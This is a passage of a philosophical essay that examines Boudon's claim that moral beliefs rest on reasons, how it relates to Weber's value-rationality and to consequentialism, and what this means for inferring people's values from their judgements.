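# Do moral beliefs rest on reasons or on consequences, and what does the answer mean for learning human values?

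## What does it mean for a moral belief to rest on reasons?

A moral belief is a belief that something is good, bad, fair or required. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have long disagreed about why people hold such beliefs, and an ordinary judgement illustrates the disagreement. A woman waiting for a train sees a thief take a wallet from a stranger's coat. She has lost nothing, does not know the victim, and will probably never meet either of them again. Yet she is indignant, and if asked, she would say that theft is wrong.

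Raymond Boudon (1999), in *La « rationalité axiologique »*, considered four explanations of why she thinks so and found each inadequate. Some anthropologists would say that every culture has its conventions and that she absorbed this one as a child, but Boudon objected that people do not regard political corruption as a lapse of manners. Some evolutionary theorists would say that natural selection gave human beings a moral sense because societies without one died out. He replied that this might explain why people have moral reactions at all, but hardly why they find television presenters overpaid and forgive sports stars who earn more. An economist might suggest that she fears for her own wallet and gains from living among people who condemn thieves, but Boudon pointed out that the witness of a theft feels indignation, which is different from fear. Functionalists, who explain norms by what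 they contribute to the working of a group, would say that people disapprove of whatever disrupts a system they are attached to. But when people are shocked that a sect will not let its members leave, he argued, they are surely not worried about the smooth running of the sect.

These objections are brief, and an opponent could answer some of them. An evolutionary theorist, for example, could say that culture fills in the details. Boudon himself proposes that the woman condemns theft because she sees strong reasons to condemn it, much as she believes any ordinary fact because she sees strong reasons to believe it.

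The comparison is between descriptive and prescriptive beliefs. A descriptive belief is a belief that something is the case, such as "the ritual brings rain". A prescriptive, or moral, belief is a belief that something is good, bad, fair or required, such as "theft is wrong".

The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) distinguished two kinds of rational action, one aimed at expected results and the other based on belief in a value. He called the second *Wertrationalität*, which the French sociologist Boudon (1934–2013) translates as "axiological rationality". Boudon took from Weber the idea that people can have reasons for their values as well as for their choice of means, and from the mid-1980s he worked towards a general theory of human behaviour based on it.

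Boudon put the moral part of the theory into four propositions. People come to hold moral beliefs by processes analogous to those that give them descriptive beliefs. They believe that X is true if they have strong reasons to believe it. They believe that X is good or just if they have strong reasons to judge it so. And they must see those reasons as objectively valid. The last proposition is important because it rules out reasons that a person merely finds convenient. A strong reason is one that she takes to be valid for anyone in her position. Boudon (2012), in *"Analytical sociology" and the explanation of beliefs*, added that people need not be consciously thinking of their reasons. He called the reasons "metaconscious", meaning that people can retrieve them more or less easily. So the woman on the platform need not rehearse an argument while she watches the thief, but she must be able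 to find the argument that moved her afterwards.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

That last condition is easy to overlook because the word "reason" has two senses. A reason justifies a belief if it really counts in favour of it. A reason explains why someone holds a belief if it helped lead her to it or helps sustain it.

Philosophers have mostly worked out the difference between reasons that justify and reasons that explain for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, but ministers may have introduced it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the murder, but nothing justifies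 it. The entry also distinguishes motivating reasons, which are whatever the agent takes to count in favour of acting. Othello's motivating reason is Desdemona's infidelity, even though it never happened. Boudon's strong reasons are closest to motivating reasons, because they are what the believer takes to count in favour of the belief.

Even a false descriptive belief can rest on reasons. Boudon retells the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's explanation of rain rituals. People perform the rituals in the season when rain is more likely anyway, so if they compare days with and without a ritual, they will find that rain and ritual go together. When a ritual fails, they suppose that somebody performed it wrongly, much as a scientist whose prediction fails will first suspect the apparatus. The correlation is spurious and the belief is false, but the reasons are intelligible and explain why people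 hold it. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons also justify the belief for people who know no better. Boudon's theory does not need an answer, since it is a theory of what people believe and why.

The opposite case, in which a person has a good reason for a belief but the reason does not explain why they hold it, causes more trouble for the theory. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) say that a belief is "based" on a reason when the person holds it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case that Keith Lehrer devised in 1971. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders because of a card reading. He then studies the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent, and he recognizes that the argument is good. But the murders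 are so grisly, and he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, that the argument alone would never have convinced him. He holds the belief only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the lawyer could still know that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman, another epistemologist, replied that if the cards alone fix the belief, it seems wrong to call it knowledge or even a justified belief.

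The woman on the platform could be in the lawyer's position. She might be able to recite an excellent argument against theft but believe theft is wrong only because of her upbringing. For Boudon to be right about her, the argument must have produced her belief or must sustain it. But a belief does not rest on everything that helps cause it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, reported in the same entry, a man sees Sylvia, is rattled, drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not one of his grounds for it. People can also forget their reasons. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but cannot say where they learned it, and epistemologists dispute whether such a belief still rests on its forgotten source. Many moral beliefs are probably like that, which counts against Boudon's assumption that people can retrieve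 their reasons.

Boudon did not always separate justifying a moral belief from explaining why people hold it. In one sentence he sets out to demonstrate that theft is bad, then corrects himself and says he means to account for the normal feeling that theft is bad. The correction matters because a sound argument against theft contributes to ethics, but it is evidence about the woman on the platform only if something connects it to her. Manzo concludes that Boudon never designed research capable of showing that reasons are the main cause of people's choices and beliefs.

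### Three meanings of "consequences"

Boudon calls many of the theories he opposes "consequentialist". The label covers three quite different claims about why the woman condemns the theft.

One claim is that people hold a moral belief because holding it benefits them. Condemning thieves may make someone feel upright, or win them their neighbours' trust. Boudon attributes to Nietzsche the view that people endorse a norm because it serves their psychic interests. He also discusses the philosopher Michael Ruse's evolutionary account, which is similar except that the benefit is reproductive and the believer is unaware of it. Such benefits might cause someone to believe that theft is wrong, but they don't make it any more likely that theft is wrong.

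Another claim is that a moral belief rests on what the judge stands to gain or lose from the thing she judges. She might believe that stealing is wrong because her own wallet would be safer if people stopped. This is the economist's explanation, and Marx's appeal to class interest is of the same kind. It differs from a benefit of holding the belief, because she would gain from a drop in theft whatever her opinion of it. The two interests can even conflict, since a shopkeeper whose best customers are thieves might gain from a drop in theft and still lose money by saying that theft is wrong.

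The word can also mean the effects of the act on everyone, including the victim's loss, the thief's gain, the unease of the other passengers, and the money people spend on locks. This is the sense that matters in ethics. Consequentialism is the theory that only the outcomes of acts for everyone make them right or wrong. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures outcomes by well-being.

Suppose the woman on the platform is a convinced utilitarian who condemns the theft because she thinks that thefts, taken together, do more harm than good. This opinion gives her no comfort, and she has nothing to gain from less theft, since she carries no wallet and is about to emigrate to a country where nobody steals. Neither explanation based on her own benefit works, yet her belief rests entirely on consequences. It also satisfies all four of Boudon's propositions, because she has reasons, they seem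 strong to her, and she takes them to be valid for anyone who looks at the same facts. So one can deny that people hold moral beliefs for their own benefit and still accept that they hold them because of how acts affect people in general.

Real moral opinions often rest on reasons about consequences. Demeulenaere (2014), in *Are there many types of rationality?*, illustrates Boudon's theory with people who support the death penalty because they believe it is effective, and who may give up their support when they find that it is not. Boudon grants that people judge institutions and acts good or bad because of consequences that everyone would agree to call good or bad, but he holds that people also have other reasons, which sometimes override those about consequences.

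When he argues, though, he often conflates the three senses. To illustrate the theory that people call a thing good if it serves their interests, he says that traffic lights are good because they help traffic to flow, but they help everyone's traffic to flow. Near the end of the same article, he describes the theories he rejects as supposing that people act and believe according to the effects on their own well-being. Yet elsewhere in it he counts the fall in infant mortality in poor countries as bad from a consequentialist point of view because it led to population growth that kept those countries poor, which is a claim about effects on whole populations. When he discusses theft, he uses both the personal and the social sense within about a page. He cites Bernard Mandeville, the eighteenth-century satirist, who observed that thieves also make work for locksmiths and lawyers, so the effects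 on society are mixed. He then complains that consequentialism cannot explain the reactions of people who have no stake in the matter, now or later.

The complaint is a good one against explanations by self-interest, but it has no force against a utilitarian, who is supposed to care about strangers. One source of the confusion is how Boudon thought about rationality. In a chapter of *Boudon Reexamined*, Demeulenaere points out that Boudon built self-interest into instrumental rationality, which is properly just the choice of suitable means to whatever end a person has. A religious zealot, for example, can be instrumentally rational in serving the faith.

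Boudon therefore needs two separate arguments. Cases where people condemn acts that do them no harm are evidence against explaining moral beliefs by self-interest. To show that people also have reasons unconnected with any consequences, he needs cases where people condemn an act even though they believe it does no harm overall. He thought theft was such a case, because the thief takes a reward without having made a matching contribution.

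### Two meanings of "cognitivism"

Boudon called his general theory "the cognitivist model", which is also the title of his article *The cognitivist model* (Boudon, 1996). The name invites another confusion, because "cognitivism" already had a meaning in metaethics, the philosophical study of what moral judgements are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* defines it as the view that moral sentences can be true or false and that to accept one is typically to believe something. A non-cognitivist holds that a person who says "theft is wrong" is typically doing something other than stating a belief, such as expressing disapproval.

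Boudon's model explains why people hold their moral views, while the metaethical doctrine concerns what kind of thing a moral view is, so someone can accept either and reject the other. Van Roojen notes in *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* that a cognitivist may be an error theorist, who thinks that all moral statements are false. An error theorist could accept all four of Boudon's propositions and add that the strong reasons people see are all mistaken, like the reasons for trusting the rain ritual. Conversely, a philosopher might think that "theft is wrong" is a true statement but that the woman on the platform believes it only because her parents drilled it into her.

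Boudon's theory fits non-cognitivism less easily, since he writes of moral beliefs throughout, but non-cognitivists could keep most of it by saying that people disapprove of what they see strong reasons to disapprove of. Evidence about what moves the woman therefore does not settle whether she is right. Demeulenaere reports that Boudon did think some norms are better than others and tend to win out in the long run, but that further claim needs its own defence.

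### Why the reasons matter for inferring values

The reasons behind a moral belief matter to anyone who tries to work out what people value from their judgements, such as a pollster reading survey answers or an engineer training an AI model on people's moral choices. They want to know what the same people would say about new cases. The woman's verdict on one theft is not enough to predict her verdict on others, because that depends on her reasons. If she is afraid for her wallet, she should care little about thefts in a city she will never visit. If she is a utilitarian, she might excuse a theft that does more good than harm, but if she thinks that nobody may take a reward without contributing, she might not. Similarly, two people may both support the death penalty, one because they think it deters murderers and the other because they think murderers deserve to die. They would give the same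 survey answer, but if they saw good evidence that executions deter nobody, perhaps only the first would change sides.

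## What did Max Weber mean by acting rationally from a value?

Boudon found the idea of axiological rationality in *Economy and Society*, an unfinished work by Weber published in 1922, two years after his death. Near the beginning, Weber sorts actions into four types according to what guides them. The passage appears in English in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), edited by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons.

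Economists usually study instrumentally rational action, in which a person weighs her ends, the means to them and the likely side effects against one another. A farmer might, for example, compare the price of a new well with the value of the crops it would save. Value-rational action comes from what Weber calls a "conscious belief in the absolute value" of some kind of behaviour, whether ethical, aesthetic or religious. The person does it for its own sake, whether or not it is likely to succeed. An example is a pacifist who refuses to fight even though he expects to go to prison and knows that the war will continue without him. Affectual action comes from emotion, as when a man hits someone who has just insulted him. Traditional action comes from long habit, as when a family says grace before dinner because they always have.

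The same act can belong to different types. In a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster gives the example of revenge, which a man may take in a rage, to deter future attacks, or because he thinks it is his duty. Even if he acts from duty, he may need considerable instrumental skill to track down his enemy. Weber wrote that most real actions mix several types, and that people mostly act on absolute values only to a slight extent. He thought that impulse or habit usually governs what people do, and that they are at best vaguely aware of what their actions mean to them.

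Weber explains why the pacifist counts as rational by comparing value-rational action with emotional action. The pacifist and the man who throws a punch in anger both act for the sake of the action itself, not for some further result. But the pacifist has consciously formulated the value that governs his conduct and plans consistently to fit it, so he will turn down a job in a munitions factory as well as a place in the army. Weber adds that absolute values are always irrational from the instrumental point of view, because the more unconditionally someone serves a value, the less he considers the consequences.

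Weber's definition covers what people do once they believe in a value. It does not explain how they came to believe in it, and his readers have disagreed about his view on this.

### Values without reasons

On the common reading, value-rational action is rational only relative to the value. It makes sense for a pacifist who holds life sacred to refuse to fight, but he has no reason to hold life sacred. He has simply chosen to, and his neighbour may just as well choose the glory of the nation. This view of values is called decisionism. Boudon named Wolfgang Mommsen and Eugène Fleischmann as scholars who lean towards it. By his account, they seem to infer from Nietzsche's influence on Weber, and from Weber's demand that science be free of value judgements, that Weber thought values irrational.

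The main support for the common reading comes from Weber's *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture given in 1917 and published in 1919. He told his audience that modern people live among competing values much as the ancients lived among competing gods. He argued that a thing can be true without being beautiful, holy or good. He did not know how anyone could decide scientifically between the value of French and German culture, since here too different gods were at war. Later writers call this his "polytheism" of values.

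But the lecture is about what science can settle. Weber denies that science can justify an ultimate value, though he could still accept that reasons explain why people hold one. A Frenchman may have what he considers excellent reasons for preferring French culture, even if no scientist could prove a German wrong. The lecture therefore supports the common reading less than it might seem to. It would be a serious problem only for the claim that Weber thought science could show which side had the better reasons. Boudon's theory requires only that believers see their reasons as objectively valid.

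### Boudon's three arguments

Boudon argues that Weber must have meant more than that people act in line with whatever values they happen to have, because he wrote of rationality and not of conformity to values. This would be a good argument if Weber had left the word unexplained, but he said that such action is rational when the person is clear about the value and consistent in following it, and the pacifist can be both without having any reason for his pacifism.

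The Weber scholar Michael Sukale doubts that the term deserves so much attention. Boudon (2004), in *Durkheim fut-il durkheimien ?*, reports Sukale's finding that Weber used it only once more after the opening pages of *Economy and Society*. Sukale concluded that it probably mattered little to Weber, and felt entitled to treat it as meaningless. Boudon replied that Weber constantly uses the idea without naming it, whenever he shows that a group had strong reasons to think something good or legitimate. He also complained that Sukale was in effect accusing Weber of a slip of the pen, which is not very interesting, whereas his own interpretation opens up a fruitful line of research. The first reply is fair, and readers can check it against Weber's studies of religion, but the second has no bearing on what Weber meant.

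Boudon also argues that Weber treated the two kinds of rationality as equals, and that value-rationality would be inferior to the instrumental kind if values had no reasons behind them. He thinks Weber listed tradition and emotion last because they matter less to the sociologist. But Weber wrote that the great bulk of everyday action comes close to the traditional type, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. Weber did put both kinds of rational action on the same list, and he regarded purely instrumental action, without any reference to fundamental values, as a limiting case. So he thought that people normally need values as well as calculation, but it does not follow that they have reasons for those values.

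Boudon's third argument starts from Weber's view that sociologists should explain what people do by understanding it, that is, by working out what it means to them. Boudon infers that a belief is caused by its meaning to the believer, and that this meaning consists of the believer's reasons. If Weber had thought that values had no reasons, he would have had to hold that moral beliefs can be understood but have no reasons, which Boudon calls a contradiction.

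It is a contradiction only if reasons are the only way to understand a belief or an action. But one can understand why a man lashes out at an insult without supposing that he had a reason in Boudon's sense, one valid for anybody in his position. Boudon concedes in the same article that tradition and emotion also move people, and that the meaning of an action therefore does not always consist of reasons. He later listed two separate postulates of his method. The first is that a sociologist can always in principle reconstruct the meaning of what people do and believe. The second is that the main cause of what they do and believe lies in that meaning, or more precisely in their reasons. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. Weber may have accepted both, but his method of understanding does not require both.

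### Roman officials and peasants

Boudon is more convincing on how Weber explained particular beliefs. Weber asked why Roman officials, soldiers and politicians were drawn to Mithraism, a cult whose members rose through a hierarchy by undergoing initiation rites. Emperors from Commodus to Julian protected it. In Boudon's retelling, these men believed that a society needs a central authority that people regard as legitimate and that follows impersonal rules. They also believed that rank should depend on competence, tested by formal procedures as in the Roman state. Mithraism presented even the divine as subject to rules, and its initiations resembled the tests officials passed to gain promotion. The cult therefore expressed in religious form principles they already thought right.

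Peasants took readily to magic and resisted monotheism. Their crops depended on unpredictable weather, which suggested to them that capricious wills governed nature, whereas a single god ought to be more coherent. The Latin word *paganus* originally meant a peasant and later became an insult for someone who would not accept the one God. Boudon (2001), in *La rationalité du religieux selon Max Weber*, adds that the saints became essential to Catholicism because they reconciled its doctrine with what peasants saw around them. He stresses that the peasants believed in many gods because the belief fitted their experience, not because it was useful to them.

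If Boudon reports him accurately, Weber explained religious beliefs by the reasons believers had for them, without assuming a peculiar "primitive mentality". Weber compared a rainmaker with a man who makes fire by rubbing sticks together. Modern people call only the rainmaker a magician, because they know that friction produces heat and that imitating rain does not produce it. Someone without that knowledge has no grounds for the distinction and may explain both the fire and the rain by spirits.

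But the peasants are poor evidence about values. Their belief that many wills govern nature was descriptive. Their magic was also largely instrumental, since they wanted rain and good harvests, and Boudon himself says that the magician is instrumentally rational. In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality* (1980), Stephen Kalberg found four types of rationality in Weber's work, distinct from the four types of action. One of them, theoretical rationality, is the effort to master the world by thinking about it, and the peasants' reasoning seems to belong there. Weber could think that people reason about how the world works but merely choose their ultimate values.

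The Roman officials are a better case, because their convictions about authority and rank were prescriptive. But a defender of the common reading could accept the whole story, in which the officials joined a cult that conformed to their political values. To show that those values also rested on reasons, one would have to explain why the officials thought rank should depend on competence. Perhaps they had seen the state work well under that rule, or perhaps they liked it because they had risen under it. Weber's explanation, as Boudon tells it, does not establish which.

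Boudon also concedes that, as Weber recognised, people usually acquire beliefs through their upbringing, and that new beliefs often spread because people trust an exceptional leader, whose authority Weber called charisma. On Boudon's interpretation, though, a belief lasts only if people also find it well founded. Reasons then explain why people keep a belief more than why they first acquire it. A boy might become a Mithraist because his father was one and remain one because the doctrine made sense to him in the army. This theory is more believable than one on which everybody reasons their way to their convictions, but it is harder to test, because one would need to know which beliefs people abandoned and why.

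### Values that nobody may trade away

Parsons offers a third reading, which concerns how people hold a value rather than where they got it. In his introduction to Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he says that the value-rational person pursues a single absolute value whatever he must sacrifice for it, while the instrumentally rational person has several values and limits his devotion to each so as not to sacrifice too much of the others. Parsons warns in a footnote that Weber later uses "value-rationality" more broadly, for any system of ultimate ends, absolute or not.

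Elster, who says he is not a Weber scholar, reaches much the same reading through economics. He suggests describing value-rationality with "lexicographic" preferences, which rank options as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match. A man with lexicographic preferences for honour considers money only when two options are equally honourable, so no amount of money compensates him for even a small loss of honour. Elster counts such behaviour as irrational, though he finds Weber more illuminating on it than on instrumental rationality.

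This reading best fits Weber's definition, which emphasizes absolute value and unconditional demands. It is also neutral between Boudon's reading and the common one. One pacifist might have reached his absolute rule after years of argument, and another might have taken it from his parents and never questioned it. If both are clear about the rule and follow it consistently, whatever the consequences, Weber would call both value-rational.

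Elster notices a gap in Weber's account that may have encouraged Boudon to conflate self-interest with concern for consequences. In one passage Weber repeatedly contrasts self-interested instrumental action with disinterested action for the sake of a value. He leaves out people who calculate carefully on behalf of others, such as a donor who compares charities to find where her money will do the most good.

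### What depends on the dispute

Boudon considers it quite secondary whether his theory is what Weber had in mind, and he is happy for readers to regard it as an original theory inspired by Weber. That seems the better description, because Weber's definition concerns actions, while Boudon's four propositions concern beliefs, and the definition doesn't require people to have reasons for their values. Weber's studies of religion come closer to Boudon's theory, but mostly where they deal with beliefs about how the world works.

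Boudon is also right that his theory could be true even if Weber never held it. But the theory loses some support, because he can no longer present Weber's explanations as successful applications of it where they work equally well if we assume that people just have the values they have.

The dispute also affects what counts as evidence. Suppose a psychologist finds people who would not break a promise for any sum of money. They fit Weber's description of value-rational action, but their refusal does not show that they have strong reasons for keeping promises, since people can be stubborn about a rule they absorbed in childhood. Another person may have concluded for good reasons that promises matter, and still break one to take an injured stranger to hospital. She weighs one value against another, so on Parsons's reading she is not value-rational, although her belief about promises is the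 sort Boudon had in mind.

### Conviction and responsibility

Weber drew a related distinction in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what his principles require and does not hold himself responsible for the results. Weber's example is the Christian who "does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord". Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility holds himself answerable for the foreseeable results of his actions. A politician who follows an ethic of conviction might refuse on principle to negotiate with a violent movement, while one who follows an ethic of responsibility would ask how many people are likely to die if he refuses.

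Weber insisted that an ethic of conviction does not mean irresponsibility and that an ethic of responsibility does not mean opportunism. The responsible politician still needs a cause he believes in. Boudon connects the two ethics with the two kinds of rationality. The resemblance is clear, but an ethic of responsibility involves both skill in choosing means and the value judgement that one ought to answer for the results.

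Boudon thinks that reasons can settle the choice between the two ethics in all but special cases, although commentators usually present it as a choice nobody can make for reasons. Sometimes, he argues, reasons of one kind clearly outweigh those of the other. When Western democracies pressed South Africa to end apartheid, the objection that the transition might be painful seemed out of place, because basic rights by their nature belong to everyone and a state cannot reserve them for one category of citizens. He treats the fall in infant mortality in poor countries the same way. Hardly anyone would propose withholding medicine from children to slow population growth and reduce poverty, and Boudon concludes that respect for human life takes priority here over bad consequences. He says that consequences take priority over principle in other cases, but gives no example.

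Weber was more doubtful. He said in the lecture that nobody can prescribe to another person which of the two ethics to follow, or when, although he also thought that a person with a true vocation for politics needs both. Boudon's claim is therefore his own, and his examples only partly support it. They do make it hard to believe that the choice is always arbitrary, since most people would think that a government which let children die to reduce poverty had made a terrible mistake, not merely chosen a different ethic. But a consequentialist would agree with them. The death of a child and another decade of apartheid are themselves very bad consequences, and someone who weighed these against the poverty and the painful transition could reach Boudon's verdict in both cases without putting any principle above results.

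## How do reasons combine to produce a moral belief?

A moral belief usually needs several reasons that together support it. Someone who thinks that night nurses deserve more pay because their work is harder must also think that harder work deserves more pay. Boudon calls a set of connected premises like this a system of reasons, and his four propositions describe how these systems produce beliefs.

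In the first, Boudon claims only that moral beliefs arise by processes analogous, not identical, to those behind factual beliefs. The two kinds of belief are alike in how they rest on other beliefs. But although a dry month counts against a forecast of rain, no observation on its own counts against the belief that harder work deserves more pay.

The second is that people believe what they have strong reasons to think true, and reasons are strong only compared with the alternatives. In his later work, Boudon explained that a person accepts a belief when the system of reasons behind it seems acceptable and she sees no other system that would lead to a different belief. People can therefore have strong reasons for a false belief if they know of no better system of reasons.

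The third proposition applies the same rule to judgements that something is good or just. Boudon (2006), in *Homo Sociologicus*, therefore treats axiological rationality as a special case of "cognitive" rationality (the search for a good explanation of something) that ends in a moral conclusion. Many philosophers since David Hume have held that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone. If they are right, the system must contain at least one moral premise.

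The fourth is that people must see their reasons as objectively valid and not merely convenient. Boudon later added that a reason seems valid to someone only if she has the impression that others would probably share it.

### The rain ritual

Durkheim's explanation of rain rituals, which comes from his study of Aboriginal religion in central Australia, shows a whole system of reasons behind a factual belief. People who depend on plants learn from experience how to look after them, but experience does not tell them why plants grow, wither and die. In Boudon's retelling, they get the answer from their religion, which is the accepted source of knowledge in their society, as science is in modern Europe. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

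1. Plants need rain.
2. Gods or spirits send the rain.
3. A properly performed ritual moves them to send it.
4. Rain falls more often around the time of the ritual than at other times.

They conclude that the ritual brings rain. All four premises are claims about facts, and the fourth is true, because the ritual is held in the rainy season.

When no rain comes, believers can blame a mistake in the ceremony or a hostile group's sorcery. Durkheim reported that when the plants grew before anyone had performed the rite, believers explained that the ancestors must have held their own ceremony underground. Besides, most useful actions sometimes fail. Opp (2014), in *The Explanation of Everything*, points out that nobody concludes from one unanswered telephone call that all future calls will go unanswered.

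Boudon uses the Duhem–Quine thesis to defend his comparison of the believers with scientists. A scientific prediction depends on many assumptions at once, so when it fails, scientists cannot tell from the failure alone which one is wrong. They can then reasonably keep a theory that explains a great deal and adjust something less important. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a scientist who blames the apparatus can check it, whereas the believers have no obvious way to check for underground ceremonies.

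Boudon prefers this explanation to two others. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl thought that people in such societies followed different rules of inference from Europeans. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that they do not believe the ritual works and perform it to express their wish for rain. Boudon answers Wittgenstein by citing the anthropologist Robin Horton, who found that Africans who had converted to Christianity still believed in magic. They told him that Christianity was good for salvation but offered no magical remedies for everyday troubles. They would be unlikely to complain about this if they used magic only to express wishes.

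This is good evidence that people believe in magic and can give reasons for it, but weaker evidence that those reasons cause the belief. Opp suggests that a member of the tribe might accept the ritual because he fears what the others would do if he didn't. He could still give an anthropologist Boudon's four premises as his reasons.

### Miners and soldiers

Boudon finds a moral system of reasons in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. On Boudon's reading, Smith asks why the English of his day thought some wages fair and others unfair. In one simple example, people accepted that the public executioner should earn a fairly high salary, even though his job took little skill and he was seldom busy, because the work was so disgusting. Their belief follows from this fact about the job and the moral premise that disgusting work deserves compensation.

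The opinion that coal miners should earn more than soldiers takes more steps. Boudon's version comes to this:

1. Mining and soldiering both require little skill and a short training. (Factual)
2. Both expose people to the risk of death. (Factual)
3. Equal contributions deserve equal rewards. (Moral)
4. A soldier who dies has sacrificed himself for his country, while a miner who dies has had an accident. (Partly factual, partly moral)
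5. Sacrifice for one's country deserves glory and other honours. (Moral)
6. Soldiers receive such honours and miners do not. (Factual)

It follows that miners should earn higher wages, to make up for the glory they miss.

No single premise would persuade anybody of this. The comparison of skill and danger shows only that the two jobs are alike, and the principle of equal rewards by itself suggests equal wages. The premises support higher wages for miners only once the difference in honours is added. If the country began to give dead miners state funerals, somebody who reasoned this way should think the case for higher wages weaker.

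But the argument depends on a premise that Boudon does not state, which is that honours and wages both compensate for the same danger. If the soldier's honours instead reward a sacrifice beyond the danger he shares with the miner, the two men should earn the same wage. Boudon also cites no evidence that Smith's contemporaries reasoned in this way. He reconstructs an argument that a typical Englishman of the time could easily have accepted, and infers that it produced the common opinion.

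### Quarrels over a desk

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills, in his book *White Collar*, described female clerks who all did the same task in one large room. Each had the same amount of space and the same furniture. They quarrelled violently over who sat at the right distance from the light or the walls, and any sign that a supervisor preferred one of them struck the others as a serious injustice. An observer might put the quarrels down to touchiness. According to Boudon, the clerks had an argument:

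1. The office exists to produce something, and every clerk contributes the same work. (Factual)
2. Equal contributions deserve equal rewards. (Moral)
3. A better-placed desk is a reward. (Factual)
4. One clerk has a better-placed desk than the others. (Factual)

Therefore she enjoys an unfair privilege.

Boudon contrasts the clerks with train passengers who want the same window seat. All the passengers have in common is that they happened to take the same train, so none of them owes the others an equal share of the view. A passenger who doesn't get the seat is annoyed but has suffered no injustice. It would be unjust if he had reserved the seat and found a stranger in it.

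Members of a traditional Israeli kibbutz can make similar complaints about privilege to those made in the office, but for a different reason. They founded the community on equality and even tried to do without money, so a small advantage violates a principle that everyone has accepted, regardless of what each member contributes.

Boudon also uses the office to explain the strength of moral feelings. He thinks that a sense of injustice is always partly emotional, and that the emotion is stronger when the reasons seem more solid. People in most workplaces can argue about whose work is worth more, but the clerks' tasks were identical, so the unfairness of a better desk was hard to dispute. Boudon cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed that the more equal a society becomes, the more unbearable people find the privileges that remain.

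But the clerks differed from the passengers in other ways. As Boudon notes, they spent every working day in that room, so a good desk was worth more to them than a window seat is to a passenger on a two-hour trip. A desk near the light might also have shown whom the supervisor favoured and who was likely to benefit later. Self-interest would then lead to bitter quarrels too. It would be better to compare the clerks with people who share a room for just as long but do different jobs. Boudon's explanation implies that these people would mind an unequal desk less, even though daylight would be worth just as much to them.

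### Half-conscious reasons

Like the woman on the platform, a clerk can lose her temper without first going through her argument. Boudon thinks that people are only half conscious of their reasons because they concentrate on what they are trying to do. The clerk may be aware only that another woman has the good desk and that this is outrageous.

Boudon's discussion of village government in Vietnam gives a better idea of what half-conscious reasoning might be. The political scientist Samuel Popkin used an economic theory to explain why traditional villages there required unanimous decisions. The theory describes a trade-off between the time a group spends reaching agreement and the risk of imposing a harmful decision on some of its members. The poorest villagers lived by gleaning, that is, by collecting what the harvesters left behind, and a majority could have voted to forbid it. Boudon supposes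 that the villagers knew this, and so had a rough, intuitive version of the theory without knowing the theory itself.

This is plausible and makes the theory less demanding, but it makes a mistake harder to detect. If the villagers had recited the economists' argument, an observer would have some evidence that it moved them. But even if they said only that unanimity was the proper way to decide, a defender of Boudon could still say they had the argument in a rough form.

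### Reasons about consequences

A system of reasons may include premises about consequences. Boudon compares such a system to a scientific theory, in which observation can test only some of the propositions. He complains that sociologists of values notice only the premises about consequences, much as some philosophers of science notice only the observations.

He thinks people sometimes rank these premises below the others. In the case of theft, he writes that reasons about consequences are "lexicographically" subordinate, which is the dictionary-like ranking Elster used to describe value-rationality. A person who ranks her reasons this way may admit that a theft has some good effects and still give them no weight against its unfairness.

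Boudon himself gives a different account of why most people in Western democracies accept that the rich should pay a moderately higher rate of income tax. In his explanation, which draws on the political scientist Stein Ringen, social peace and the dignity of all require help for the poor. The middle class must pay much of the cost because it is so large, but it would not think this fair unless the rich paid proportionately more. If the rate rose too steeply for the rich, however, they would move their money abroad and the whole country would lose.

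Here a consequence limits how far people follow a principle of fairness. If they ranked fairness strictly above consequences, they would support a steeper tax whenever it was fairer, even if it drove money abroad. Instead, they seem to weigh the two against each other. So Boudon's theory allows for more than one way of combining reasons, but it has no general rule for when people rank them and when they weigh them.

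### Kant, Rawls and Scanlon

Boudon thinks that a person who condemns theft has a theory of how society ought to work, and that the wrongness of theft follows from it. Likewise, a clerk in Mills's office would start from an idea of what a fair office is like. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal rules, that they could will everyone to follow. Boudon thinks people do not actually judge this way, by asking, for example, whether everyone could steal.

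The American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. Boudon groups Kant's and Rawls's theories together as rational theories of moral feeling that do not depend on consequences, and says they are less general than his own. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kant and Rawls were mainly asking what is right, whereas Boudon wants to explain what people think is right. A clerk's belief about her desk may be mistaken by Kant's or Rawls's standard and still be the sort of belief that Boudon's theory covers.

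T. M. Scanlon's idea of a "judgement-sensitive attitude", from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is closer to Boudon's. An ideally rational person would have such an attitude when she judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it when she judged that there was not. Indignation is judgement-sensitive. An ideally rational clerk would stop being indignant if she learned that the woman by the window had poor eyesight and needed the light. Hunger is not judgement-sensitive, since it does not go away when someone decides that she has no reason to eat.

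But Scanlon's definition concerns a rational person, and real people can stay angry when they no longer have a reason to be. Boudon needs the stronger claim that real people's moral beliefs usually follow their reasons.

### Which beliefs are the reasons?

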